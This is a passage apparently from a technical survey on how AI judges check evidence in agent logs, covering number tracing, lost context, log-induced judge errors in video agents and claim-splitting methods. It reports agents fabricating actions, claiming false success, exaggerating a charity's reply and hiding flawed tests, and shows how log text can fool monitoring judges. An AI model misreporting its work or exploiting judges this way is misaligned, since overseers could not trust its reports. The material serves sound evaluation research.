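- A "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

To catch such cases, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that uses no language model. It works as follows:

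1. Collect the numbers in the paper, together with the words around them. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column header and caption.
2. Collect the numbers in the result files, together with the words attached to them, such as a column header or the rest of a log line. Leave out the agent's prose and code, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. Find the entries in the result files that equal the paper's number after rounding, ignoring bulk data. If there are none, label the number "untraced".
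4. Score each matching entry by how many words it shares with the paper's description, and keep the best score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence.
6. Certify the number if its score is at least 0.12 and beats every decoy. Otherwise, label it "unattributed".

If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set attached to the entry, the score is

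s = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words across both. If the paper's description has nine words, the entry has four, and they share three, the score is 3 ÷ (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. Long, generic descriptions score lower because they increase the number of different words.

The decoys guard against coincidence. For a reported value of 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out the value itself. If one of them scores as well as the reported value, the words fit similar results too and don't identify this one.

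One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. It scored 0.38, no decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

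The researchers compared the checker with a plain search for the value and with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model the same labelling guide, passage from the paper and three best-matching entries that the human annotators had. They ran the comparison on the 129 numbers they had not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Accepted | Traceable | Precision | Recall |
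|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Checker and model agree | 52 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The plain search is almost useless because it accepts nearly everything. Across all 211 numbers, the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted 7. The two still have the same precision because the model also accepted many more traceable numbers. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates the errors but leaves nearly half the traceable numbers uncertified.

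The table overstates the checker's recall because the researchers deliberately included extra numbers that it had certified. After correcting for this, they estimate that it certifies about a third of traceable numbers. Of the 31 numbers it did not certify in the final test sample, 19 were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right. The checker often missed traceable numbers because a sentence with several numbers diluted the match or because another entry happened to score higher.

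The two parts of the checker catch different errors. On the human-labelled numbers, word matching raised precision from 0.77 to 0.92, and adding the decoy test didn't raise it further. But on numbers the researchers had altered to be wrong, word matching alone certified 18.9%, while the full checker certified 1.3%. The decoy test would therefore matter most if an agent invented a number.

The human labels are also imperfect. The annotators were members of the research team, and when one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier answers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". Some of the numbers counted as traceable here may therefore not be traceable.

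The researchers then ran the checker on 99 submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers but only 14% of those in Claude Opus 5.5's. Yet the benchmark's judge had given Opus 5.5 high marks for integrity, and 99% of Opus 5.5's values were somewhere in its files. The judge applied only about 2.4 criteria on number traceability to each submission. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it checked a few headline results that were correct and missed problems in the rest.

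The checker depends on result files with descriptive labels, which many agent logs lack. Its main idea is easier to apply to logs. To confirm that $72 is a refund, a program has to find that amount in a field or line about refunds.

### What a match leaves open

A snippet can pass all these checks and still fail to support the verdict. Yu and colleagues tested CAVERT on 432 logs and found that it missed 54 of 153 violations. When they replaced the model's reading of the logs with correct answers and kept the same verdict rules, it missed none. CAVERT's source checks could reject a false reference but couldn't correct the model when it overlooked or misunderstood an event. In the clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

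Suppose a judge decides that the agent in the refund log checked eligibility, and quotes "I checked your eligibility" from event 7. The finding passes every step because the event exists, the words match exactly, and the judge correctly names the agent as their source. Yet the quotation shows only that the agent told the customer it had checked. An analyst could add a rule that only tool results count as evidence of what the agent did, much as Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude the agent's prose. That would reject event 7, but the judge could then quote the order lookup in event 2 as the eligibility check. That string would also match, and someone would have to know that looking up a price is not the same as checking eligibility.

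## How a real snippet can mislead

A snippet can be exact and correctly attributed but still mislead, because its meaning depends on words the judge left out. In the refund log, for example, the request in event 4 seems to show an $80 refund if a judge quotes it without the timeout.

### Seven kinds of lost context

There are at least seven ways for this to happen. The examples are all invented.

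| Kind | Snippet | Rest of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Planned but not done | "Next I'll run the full test suite" | The agent never runs it |
| Attempted but failed | A request to refund $80 | The tool returns "timeout, no refund issued" |
| Later reversed | "Backups enabled" | Sixty events later, the agent turns backups off to free disk space |
| About another object | "48 tests passed" | The tests cover a different module from the one the agent changed |
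| Conditional | "I will delete the old records" | The sentence starts with "If you confirm", and the user never does |
| Only read by the agent | "Disable the login check" | The line comes from a setup guide that the agent opened but didn't follow |
| Chosen selectively | "Accuracy: 91%" | Nine other runs of the same experiment scored between 68% and 74% |

The context missing from a snippet can be almost anywhere in the log. A failed attempt is usually the easiest to catch, since the tool's output is in the same event or the next one. A condition may be in the same sentence as the quotation, but if a judge cuts off "If you confirm", an exact-match check will still pass because the remaining words are one unbroken passage. The name of the object often comes earlier. For example, an agent may open a test database once and then run dozens of commands that don't name it. A reversal can come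 thousands of events later. With selective quotation, no single passage supplies the missing context, so a reader has to know how many comparable results the log contains.

A snippet taken out of context can make an agent look better or worse than it was. The line about the test suite makes a careless agent look careful, and the line from the setup guide makes an agent look reckless when it did nothing wrong.

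Sun and colleagues built their behaviour graph into a review tool for the coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks they adapted from real problems with such agents. In one task, the checks on a connection to an outside service passed only because they reused stored responses instead of contacting the service. In another, a new method scored higher than the baseline, but the two had unequal search budgets. A judge could have quoted the passed checks and the higher score word for word. Codex didn't tell the user about either problem until it had the review tool.

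### The FeedbackTrace rubric

For FeedbackTrace, their test of whether a judge can find the decision a user should check, Sun and colleagues wrote rules for when snippets count as evidence. The claim to be proved is a reference description of what the agent decided and how this affected the task. The rubric treats all the cited units as one set and asks three questions about it:

- Is it evidence? The set must support at least one fact that the claim needs. It must concern the same decision, not merely the same file or topic, and it must not contradict the claim about the behaviour, object, scope or "key state".
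- Is it direct? The set must state a necessary fact explicitly, and a reader must be able to confirm that fact without looking at any other event. Ordinary paraphrase is fine. A reader shouldn't have to infer an unstated intention, cause or result.
- Is it sufficient? The set must cover every fact that the claim needs.

A set that meets all three conditions scores 1. A set that is evidence but is indirect or insufficient scores 0.5, and a set that isn't evidence scores 0.

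The "key state" condition covers several of the errors in the table. The rubric lists four pairs of states that a judge must not confuse: planned and executed, attempted and succeeded, read and modified, and claimed verification and actual verification. If the claim needs one state and the snippet shows the other, the snippet scores 0 rather than counting as weak evidence.

Event 4 in the refund log doesn't support the claim that the agent refunded $80, because it shows only an attempt, and the timeout contradicts the claim. But events 4 and 5 are direct evidence that the agent tried to pay before it read the policy. Event 7 doesn't support the claim that the agent checked eligibility, because it contains only a statement that the check was done.

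The instructions to annotators also specify which type of unit can support each type of claim. A tool call without a confirmed result proves only that the agent attempted an action, so a claim that it completed the action needs a successful tool result. A claim about a plan, a refusal or a choice about the scope of the work must be supported by the message in which the agent states it. User messages can't serve as evidence, but they provide important context, since a user may later approve or reject what the agent decided.

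Two language models applied the rubric. The typical gap between their average evidence scores was at most 0.034, compared with 0.095 for scores of whether a monitor had named the right decision. Each average covers 100 sessions, so the models may have disagreed more often about individual sessions than these gaps suggest.

The rubric is harder to use on a new verdict. In FeedbackTrace, the scoring model is given a claim that people have already reviewed and reference evidence for it, but someone checking a new verdict has neither. The rubric also covers only the cited units, so it can miss a reversal or a contrary result elsewhere in the log unless the reference evidence already accounts for it.

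### The agent's own account

Much of a log consists of the agent's own plans, thoughts and reports. These are tempting to quote because they often state the judge's conclusion outright. In the refund log, for example, the agent's statement "I checked your eligibility" is more convenient to quote than any tool result.

Early judges often accepted agents' false claims about what they had done. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, which means at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed. In one run, the user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but stated that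 it had succeeded, and the judge gave it credit for the filter.

Judges can also credit an agent with more than it did or claimed. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart, reported finding it, and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had "purchased" it. The judge made the planned-but-not-done error even though the agent had said nothing false.

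The judges in that study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the error rates are out of date. But *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found the same weakness in several newer judges, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted more failed web tasks when only the agent's reasoning text changed.

Agents sometimes report actions they never took. Transluce, which makes Docent, a tool for searching and summarising agent logs, investigated this in OpenAI's o3 model. *Welcome to Docent* calls it o3's "tendency to hallucinate fabricated actions". A judge could quote such a report accurately even though the log contains no matching tool call.

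Repetition can make a false report look well supported. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows a group of agents that offered a tool to charities by email. One charity, Heifer, replied that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The Claude models exaggerated this further over tens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when the agent o3 had done so, and once credited the test to Heifer's senior director. A judge looking for corroboration could find many matching statements in these emails, but they all stem from the single reply in which Heifer politely declined.

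### How the log changes a verdict on video

Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, measured how much an agent's log can change a verdict when the real evidence stays the same. The experiment used agents that make videos. The agent plans the shots, calls a model to generate the clips, and sends the result to a judge, which decides whether the clip meets the user's request. If the judge rejects it, the agent tries again. Some of these systems also show the judge the agent's log, so that it can find where a long job went wrong.

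Xu generated clips from prompts that asked for two events in order, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it, and from prompts that asked for only the first event. The judge had to decide whether the second event happened. About a third of the clips meant to stop after the first event went on to show the second, so Xu labelled the clips by eye. After Xu removed ambiguous clips, 109 remained. The second event happened in 50 of them. The other 59 were near misses, such as a person holding the mug but never drinking.

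Each judge saw 16 frames per clip. Xu changed only the accompanying text, which was a narration, a subtitle within the frames, or a log of the agent's tool calls. The text either supported or contradicted the claim that the event had happened. The table shows how often each judge accepted the clips with no text and with a log.

| Judge | Event missing, no text | Event missing, log supports it | Event present, no text | Event present, log contradicts it |
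|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 96% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 88% | 88% |

The three open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download and run, accepted 78% to 90% of the failed clips when given a supporting log. Narration and subtitles misled the largest model much less often than the 8B model, but the log misled it almost as often. An instruction to ignore logs and other text lowered the three models' acceptance rates only to between 41% and 63%.

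These figures need some care because the supporting log contained, along with the record of tool calls, a line reporting that an event check had found all the events present. A judge has some reason to trust such a line, even though this one was false.

In a later test, the log recorded only the parsed request, the plan and a "success" status from the video generator, with no claim that anyone had checked the clip. Qwen3-VL-8B still accepted 72% of 36 failed clips, compared with 14% when it saw only the frames. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 25% with the log and 8% without it. The status was accurate, since the generator had returned a file, but the judges apparently treated it as evidence that the clip showed what the user wanted. This is the same confusion between attempting a task and succeeding at it, but here it came from a tool result instead of the agent's own words.

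The frontier models did much better, though Xu tested GPT-5.5 on 67 of the 109 clips and Claude Opus 5 on only 26. Ten of those 26 were failures, so Claude Opus 5's 10% is a single clip. The frontier models were also still affected to some extent. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 27% of the failures when a subtitle stated that the event had happened, up from 12%. A separate test involved judging whether the same person appeared in two shots. Claude Opus 5 accepted all 17 matching pairs without a log, but only 76% of them when the log listed a new character as generated for the second shot.

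Without text, the frontier models were about as accurate as Qwen3-VL-8B, so better vision doesn't explain their advantage. Xu conjectures that the Qwen models learned during training to treat tool logs as authoritative, and that the frontier models learned to give them less weight.

#### Why near misses are vulnerable

Text should matter most when the judge is unsure about the frames. Let ℓ be the judge's log-odds of accepting a clip from the frames alone, and w the amount that the text adds. The text then changes the probability of acceptance by

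σ(ℓ + w) − σ(ℓ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Raising a clip's chance of acceptance from 19% to 90%, as happens on average for Qwen3-VL-8B, requires a w of about 3.65. The same w would raise a 0.1% chance to only about 4%.

Xu's results on real videos of people doing simple actions partly fit this. When the log named an action that the video clearly didn't show, the two Qwen3 models became at most six percentage points more likely to accept it. But when the log contradicted a correct clip, acceptance across the three open-weight judges fell from 80–89% to 0–21%.

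Snippets from an agent's log probably have a similar effect. A confident sentence from the agent shouldn't matter much when the tool results are clear, but it could determine the verdict when they are ambiguous, as with the "pending" refund in event 6.

#### What happens when the agent can try again

Xu also simulated the repair loop, in which the agent can regenerate a clip that the judge rejects. A clip that the judge accepts at the start never gets repaired. If the judge wrongly accepts a share α of the failed clips at the start, at most 1 − α of them can really be fixed by the end, however good the agent is. For Qwen3-VL-8B with the log, α was 0.72, so the limit was 28%. In the simulation, exactly 28% were really fixed, while the judge reported that 100% had passed. This happened without the agent trying to fool the judge, and when a language model chose the repairs, it always chose to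 regenerate the clip.

One judge's mistake can also become another's evidence. Some systems run a cheap model as a checker during the work and a stronger one at the end. When Xu wrote the 8B model's verdict into the log as a tool result, the share of failures that the 32B model accepted rose from 25% to 69%. Xu models the rate as

α + p(1 − α)c

where α is the stronger judge's own rate of false acceptance (0.08), c is the checker's (0.72), and p is how often the stronger judge follows a false pass that it would otherwise have rejected. A result of 0.69 gives p = 0.92. For anyone who reads logs, this means that an entry such as "check passed" may record an earlier model's opinion. Its value depends on what that model looked at.

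#### Showing each check only the evidence that can settle it

Xu proposes least-privilege judging, which means deciding in advance what kind of evidence can settle each requirement and showing the judge only that. The judge gets only the frames when checking "the woman drinks from the mug" and only the log when checking "the agent wrote a plan before generating the video". Subtitles are part of the frames, so a program finds text in the images and blurs it.

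With this method, the share of failed clips that the simulated loop really fixed rose from 28% to 86% for the 8B model and from 75% to 92% for the 32B model. The cost per clip for the 8B model tripled because the agent now had to regenerate the failures. The 8B model could still answer questions about the process from the log alone, with 89% to 100% accuracy on four such requirements. Its accuracy was lower than when it also saw the frames on only one of them (89%, down from 93%).

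The method removes errors caused by irrelevant text, but not the judge's mistakes about the frames. It also can't hide text that belongs to the scene, such as a plan written on a whiteboard. Someone who already uses a frontier judge may gain little from it. Its advantage is that it doesn't require knowing how much a particular judge trusts logs.

Xu tested this on video, but the idea also applies to other logs. A judge needs the tool results, not the agent's reply, to decide whether a customer received money, but it needs the reply to decide what the agent told the customer. A verdict that the agent misled the customer requires both, though an analyst can have the judge settle each fact separately and then compare the answers.

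More context doesn't always improve a verdict, even when it comes from the environment. Lù and colleagues varied what a GPT-4o mini judge could see of the final web page. Its precision was 60.7% with no view of the page, 64.5% with a screenshot, and 62.1% with both a screenshot and a text version, though these differences are small.

### When the agent's words are good evidence

When a verdict is about what the agent said, the agent's own message is the best evidence. For example, event 7 of the refund log is the best evidence that the agent told the customer it had checked eligibility. Likewise, a message is the best evidence that the agent stated a plan or refused a request.

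Reasoning can also be evidence of intent. If an agent writes "I'll remove this check so the tests pass" and then removes it, the sentence helps distinguish cheating from a clumsy repair. The thought in event 3, "eligibility is fine", suggests that the agent had considered eligibility and treated it as settled before reading the policy.

An agent's reasoning is limited evidence even of its intent. Investigations by AISI and Anthropic showed that reasoning can leave out cheating or be biased, so the absence of an admission is weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat. A thought that counts against the agent is therefore probably more credible than one that excuses it.

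Courts make a similar distinction. They usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But they may admit the same statement to show what a person said or had heard. Likewise, if an agent acted on a false entry in a file, the entry is good evidence of what information the agent had, even though what it says is false.

### The rule of completeness

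US federal courts also have a rule against misleading excerpts. Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can require the introduction of any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023) reprints the rule as amended in December 2023, with the drafting committee's note. In the committee's example, a defendant admits that he owned the murder weapon but adds that he sold it months before the murder. If the prosecution quotes only the admission, the defence can introduce the rest, even though it would otherwise be hearsay.

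Bouck (2025), in *Two Rules of Completeness*, describes two standards for how much of the rest of a statement a court should admit when one side quotes part of it. The narrow standard admits only what clarifies the quoted part, while the broad one admits whatever the jury needs to understand it in context. US courts have generally preferred the narrow standard, but Bouck argues for the broad one. In one murder case, prosecutors showed parts of a videotaped interview in which the suspect seemed to have no remorse. The trial judge excluded other parts in which the suspect cried, and an appeals court upheld the decision under the narrow standard. However, the judge had also offered to play the whole video, which fits the broad standard better.

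Showing a fixed window of the log around a snippet, say five events on each side, is easy to program, but it may cut an action in half or fill up with the agent's commentary. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, whom Bouck quotes, believed the unit to preserve was a whole thought, not a paragraph or a page. In a log, the nearest equivalent is a whole action, made up of the request that prompted it, the tool call and the result.

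The rule is meant to correct a misleading impression, which is a narrower purpose than presenting all the evidence. According to the committee's note, the rule doesn't admit a second statement merely because it contradicts the first. A defendant who denied guilt and later confessed can't use the rule to introduce the denial unless the confession is misleading without it. Otherwise, the defence has to find another way to present contrary evidence. Similarly, an analyst who restores a snippet's context still has to look elsewhere in the log for evidence against the verdict.

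### Checking the context

Four checks cover most of the errors in the table:

1. Label each snippet by who produced it. The label should distinguish the user, the agent's reasoning, its messages, its tool calls and the tool results. It should also mark text from a file or web page that the agent opened. A tool result of "pending" reports on an action, whereas a sentence in a setup guide doesn't.
2. Widen the window to the whole action. Include the full sentence, the tool call with its result, and the earlier event that shows which file, account or order the agent was working on.
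3. Search forward for reversals. A program can list every later event that mentions the same file, account or order, and a judge can then read those events for changes.
4. Search for contrary evidence. Ask a second judge, which hasn't seen the explanation from the first, to find the best evidence for the opposite verdict.

Suppose a judge cites the request in event 4 to show that the customer received $80. The event is labeled as the agent's tool call, so it can prove only an attempt. The timeout is visible in the wider window, and a forward search turns up a later request for $72, which was still pending when the log ended.

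The label alone rules out event 7 as evidence that the agent checked eligibility. A wider window would include event 6, and a judge might infer from the accepted refund that the agent had checked. This is a reason to add tool results and user messages first, and to leave out the agent's commentary unless the question is about what the agent said or intended.

Xu's experiment supports keeping sources apart, and the FeedbackTrace rules already require each call to stay with its result. There is less evidence on how many errors the two searches catch. A forward search by name can miss an indirect reversal. For example, an agent that restores a whole database from an old backup can undo a change without naming the record. The search for contrary evidence is the only one of the four that addresses selective quotation. The second judge's snippets need the same checks as the first's, though, because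 a model that has to argue for one side will usually find something to quote.

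## Testing whether the snippets are enough for the verdict

A snippet can be genuine, correctly attributed and in context but still establish only part of a verdict. The verdict "skipped a required check" implies that a rule existed, that it applied to this refund, and that the agent never did the required check. Event 5 of the refund log proves only that the rule existed. To test whether the cited snippets are enough, an analyst has to list each claim the verdict implies and find evidence for it.

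### Splitting the verdict into claims

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the verdict into atomic claims, each stating one fact that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. Link each claim to the snippets that bear on it.
3. Decide whether those snippets entail the claim, contradict it or leave it open. They entail it if a careful reader who accepts the snippets must also accept the claim, without adding facts from elsewhere.
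4. Combine the results.

If a verdict is split into claims, the claims must cover everything the verdict requires. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely it is that an agent succeeded at its task. It uses a language model to divide "the agent succeeded" into claims that are each necessary for the verdict and together sufficient for it. For a coding agent that had to fix a bug, the claims might be "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". If the model left out the second, a judge could find good evidence for every remaining claim and still approve a repair that broke something else.

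The model then attaches evidence from the log to each claim and labels it as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. In the paper's example, the agent runs the repaired function at step 14 and gets the right output, which supports the claim that the repair works. At steps 20 to 25, the agent gives up on running the project's tests because some software won't install, and the model labels these steps "unverified". This third label is useful because agents often stop before confirming that an action worked, and a judge with only two labels would have to count that as success or failure.

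A claim may need several snippets to support it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in one year to expand into healthcare. Two documents each mention one acquisition, and a third describes the company's strategy. The documents support the claim only when combined, so a checker that tests one snippet at a time would reject it.

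Keyword matching can help with the second step but can't replace the third. *DynaRev* (2026) tests web agents whose instructions change partway through. A program uses matching words to find pages that may support a claim, and a model then reads those pages. If none provides enough evidence, the claim remains unverified.

For the third step, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) separates the model that gathers evidence from the one that checks it. The judge, SAURON, must submit each claim with its type and the location of its source. A program compares exact values, such as a savings goal of $20,000. Claims that need interpretation go to a second model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. This keeps the first model's reasoning from influencing the check and shows whether the passage alone supports the claim.

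### Why one unsupported claim can sink a verdict

If a verdict requires all its claims to be true, it can't be more certain than the weakest of them. Suppose a judge is 95% sure of three claims and 30% sure of a fourth. The average is 79%, which makes the verdict look fairly safe. King and colleagues multiply instead:

P(verdict) ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This gives 0.95³ × 0.30, or about 26%. Multiplying assumes that the claims are independent once the judge has read the log, which often isn't true. But even without that assumption, the probability that all n claims are true must lie between these limits:

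max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(verdict) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

In the example, the limits are 15% and 30%. No amount of evidence for the other three claims can raise the verdict's probability above 30%. Small doubts also add up. If a verdict depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% probability, its probability is only about 60%.

Some verdicts need only one of several claims to hold. For example, "The agent broke at least one rule" is true if the evidence establishes a single breach, even if the evidence for the others is weak. Before combining the evidence for separate claims, an analyst has to decide whether the verdict needs all of them or only one.

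King and colleagues tested their method on runs from three benchmarks. When they asked the model Qwen-3.8 27B directly how confident it was that the agent had succeeded, the average gap between its confidence and the actual success rate was 0.18, 0.49 and 0.41 on the three benchmarks. Having the model score each claim and then multiplying the scores reduced the gap to 0.09, 0.13 and 0.11. Splitting the judgment into claims did little by itself. On a separate set of 495 runs, the gap was 0.35 when the model saw the claims and evidence but gave a single overall confidence, and 0.10 when it scored the claims separately and a program multiplied the scores.

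The method was less good at telling successes from failures. On those 495 runs, it gave a successful run a higher score than a failed one 68% of the time. When the model was simply told to think in terms of claims, the figure was 73%. Multiplication always lowers the total, so part of the improvement probably comes from correcting the model's overconfidence. The method gives a more accurate estimate of how far to trust a set of verdicts, but it isn't necessarily better at finding the wrong ones.

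An analyst also has to decide how to treat claims that remain open. SAURON judges each requirement as either met or unmet. If its budget runs out, it marks the remaining requirements as unmet and notes that evidence is missing. The effect of this default depends on how the requirement is worded. Missing evidence counts against the agent if the requirement is "the agent checked eligibility", but in its favor if the requirement is "the agent skipped the eligibility check". A third verdict such as "undetermined", which CAVERT uses, avoids this problem.

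### What each kind of verdict needs

| Verdict | Evidence needed | In the refund log |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | One event that records it | Event 6: the tool accepts a $72 refund as "pending" |
| It happened in this order | Both events and their positions | The first refund attempt (4) precedes the policy lookup (5) |
| It never happened | A search of the complete log | None of the four tool calls is an eligibility check |
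| It happened a certain number of times | Every instance, and a rule for what counts as one | Two refund requests, one of them accepted |
| It caused the result | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise | None |
| The agent intended it | The act, what the agent knew, and grounds for ruling out a mistake | Event 5 shows that the agent had seen the rule |

A claim that something didn't happen needs a definition of what would have counted, a search of every place in the log where it could appear, and reason to believe that the log would have recorded it. Sanayei and colleagues limit each such claim to what the judge has searched. To show that an agent never called a particular tool, a program checks every recorded tool call. A keyword search with no matches isn't enough, because the agent may have used other words. A shortened view of an event isn't enough either, because their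 judge initially sees at most the first 6,000 characters and the evidence could come later. Even a complete search for a tool call proves only that the agent didn't call that tool, since it might have done the same thing another way.

Claims about "all" or "none" need the same coverage. SAURON's instructions require a judge to scan every sheet before certifying a spreadsheet as free of errors, because the main sheet can be clean while another is full of broken formulas.

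It is easier to check that an agent did not make a tool call than that it did not say something. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that handle calls about utility bills, and compared a language model's checks with those of a program. The two agreed on all 34 checks that the agent had not called a forbidden tool, and on all 97 checks that it had not used an account tool before verifying the caller. They agreed on 95 of 97 checks of whether it had spoken private information before verification. The difference is small, but it makes sense because tool calls have fixed names, whereas an agent can reveal a postal code in many ways.

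A count can look right even when some of the instances counted are wrong. HANSEL's extractor returned about as many evidence pages as its researchers had marked, but some were the wrong pages. The count also depends on what qualifies as an instance. The refund log contains two refund requests, one accepted refund and no confirmed payment, so the answer to "how many refunds did the agent make?" could be two, one or zero.

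Establishing a cause usually requires evidence from outside a single log. Meyer and colleagues varied the background noise across repeats of the same tasks. Agents completed 38.7% of calls with clean audio and 8.6% with a television playing, so it is reasonable to attribute the drop to the television. Agents also completed 56.3% of calls in which the customer made two requests but only 23.8% of those with four. Meyer and colleagues don't attribute this drop to the number of requests alone, because the longer calls were different tasks. The refund log doesn't establish that the customer received money improperly because the agent skipped the check. It doesn't show whether the customer was eligible, and if they were, the check would have changed nothing.

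An act alone can't establish intent, because a mistake can produce the same act. To show that the agent lied in event 7, a judge would need evidence that the agent knew it hadn't checked eligibility. The agent had read the rule two events earlier, which is some evidence that it knew. But its thought in event 3, "eligibility is fine", suggests it may have believed the matter was settled. The snippets therefore support the claim that the agent told the customer something false much better than the claim that it lied.

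### The skipped eligibility check

The verdict "the agent skipped the eligibility check" splits into at least five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A rule required an eligibility check before a refund | Event 5 | Supported |
| The agent issued a refund | Event 6 | Supported, though the payment was pending |
| The agent made no eligibility check before the refund | All tool calls: events 2, 4, 5 and 6 | Supported if the log is complete |
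| The refund tool did not check eligibility itself | None | Open |
| The agent had a way to check | None | Open |

The third claim depends on what counts as a check. Event 2 returned only a price, so it doesn't qualify. If it had also returned the purchase date, and the shop accepted returns within 30 days, reading the date might have been the check. A judge that only searched for a tool named "check_eligibility" would miss that kind of check.

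The two open claims are easy to overlook. If the refund tool automatically rejects ineligible orders, as some do, the check took place even though the agent never requested it. If the agent had no way to look up eligibility, saying it "skipped" the check would be misleading, although it still should not have issued the refund. The descriptions of the agent's tools, if the log includes them, would probably settle both points.

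In event 7, the agent told the customer it had checked, which appears to contradict the third claim. A careful judge should mention this and explain that it doesn't change the result because no tool result supports the agent's statement.

If the tool descriptions are missing, the analyst can still return a narrower verdict, such as "no eligibility check appears in the log before the refund". This stops short of an accusation, but the snippets are enough to support it, and a reader can confirm it from the log.

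### EVIDENT: right answers without enough evidence

*EVIDENT*, by Nam, Cho and colleagues, measures how often an agent's answer looks successful when the agent never saw enough evidence to justify it. It has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. Some require the agent to match everyday words to a site's own terms, and others require it to infer unstated needs or use visual cues such as badges and photos.

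For each task, people listed what an agent must see to justify an answer. In one task, a finance worker with no technical background wants a data analytics certificate from Coursera. The agent has to find a description or curriculum that covers data analytics, confirm that the program suits beginners and awards a certificate, and see its title and provider. It can recommend any program that meets these requirements and reach it by any route.

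To test whether the requirements reflected more than one person's opinion, two annotators independently wrote lists of requirements for 50 of the tasks. A third annotator judged the two lists equivalent for 48 tasks (96%) and found that the original lists for 49 tasks (98%) followed the annotation rules.

A language model judges each run in three steps:

1. It extracts the visible text from every screenshot, along with visual details such as icons, badges and the contents of photos. It is not allowed to judge success at this stage.
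2. It splits the agent's answer into claims, and links both the claims and the requirements to items of extracted evidence.
3. It decides whether that evidence explicitly supports each claim and requirement.

The instructions for the third step include the rule "Partial support is not enough." A product's name on the page shows that the product exists, but not that it is easy to use. If the judge's explanation needs a word such as "likely" or "suggests", the judge must mark the claim as unsupported.

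The researchers then calculate three success rates. For each task t in the set T, s(t) is 1 if the answer completes the task, e(t) is 1 if the agent saw all the required evidence, and g(t) is 1 if the evidence supports all the main claims in the answer. Each value is 0 if its condition isn't met.

- Task success rate: TSR = Σ s(t) ÷ |T|
- Evidence success rate: ESR = Σ s(t)·e(t) ÷ |T|
- Grounded success rate: GSR = Σ s(t)·e(t)·g(t) ÷ |T|

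The gap between TSR and ESR is the share of tasks in which the answer looked successful but evidence was missing. The gap between ESR and GSR is the share in which the agent saw the required evidence but claimed more than that evidence supported.

| Agent | English TSR | English ESR | English GSR | Korean TSR | Korean ESR | Korean GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% | 81.3% | 70.7% | 45.3% |
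| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57.1% | 51.4% | 45.7% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Fara-7B | 57.1% | 50.0% | 35.7% | 8.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.3% | 35.7% | 22.9% | 24.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |

The models' ranking depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more of the English tasks than GPT-5.4 (80% versus 70%), but fewer of its answers had enough evidence (36% versus 51%). Across both languages, Gemini appeared to succeed on 83.2% of tasks. In 12.7% of all tasks, it succeeded without seeing the required evidence, and in another 21.8% it saw the evidence but its claims went beyond it.

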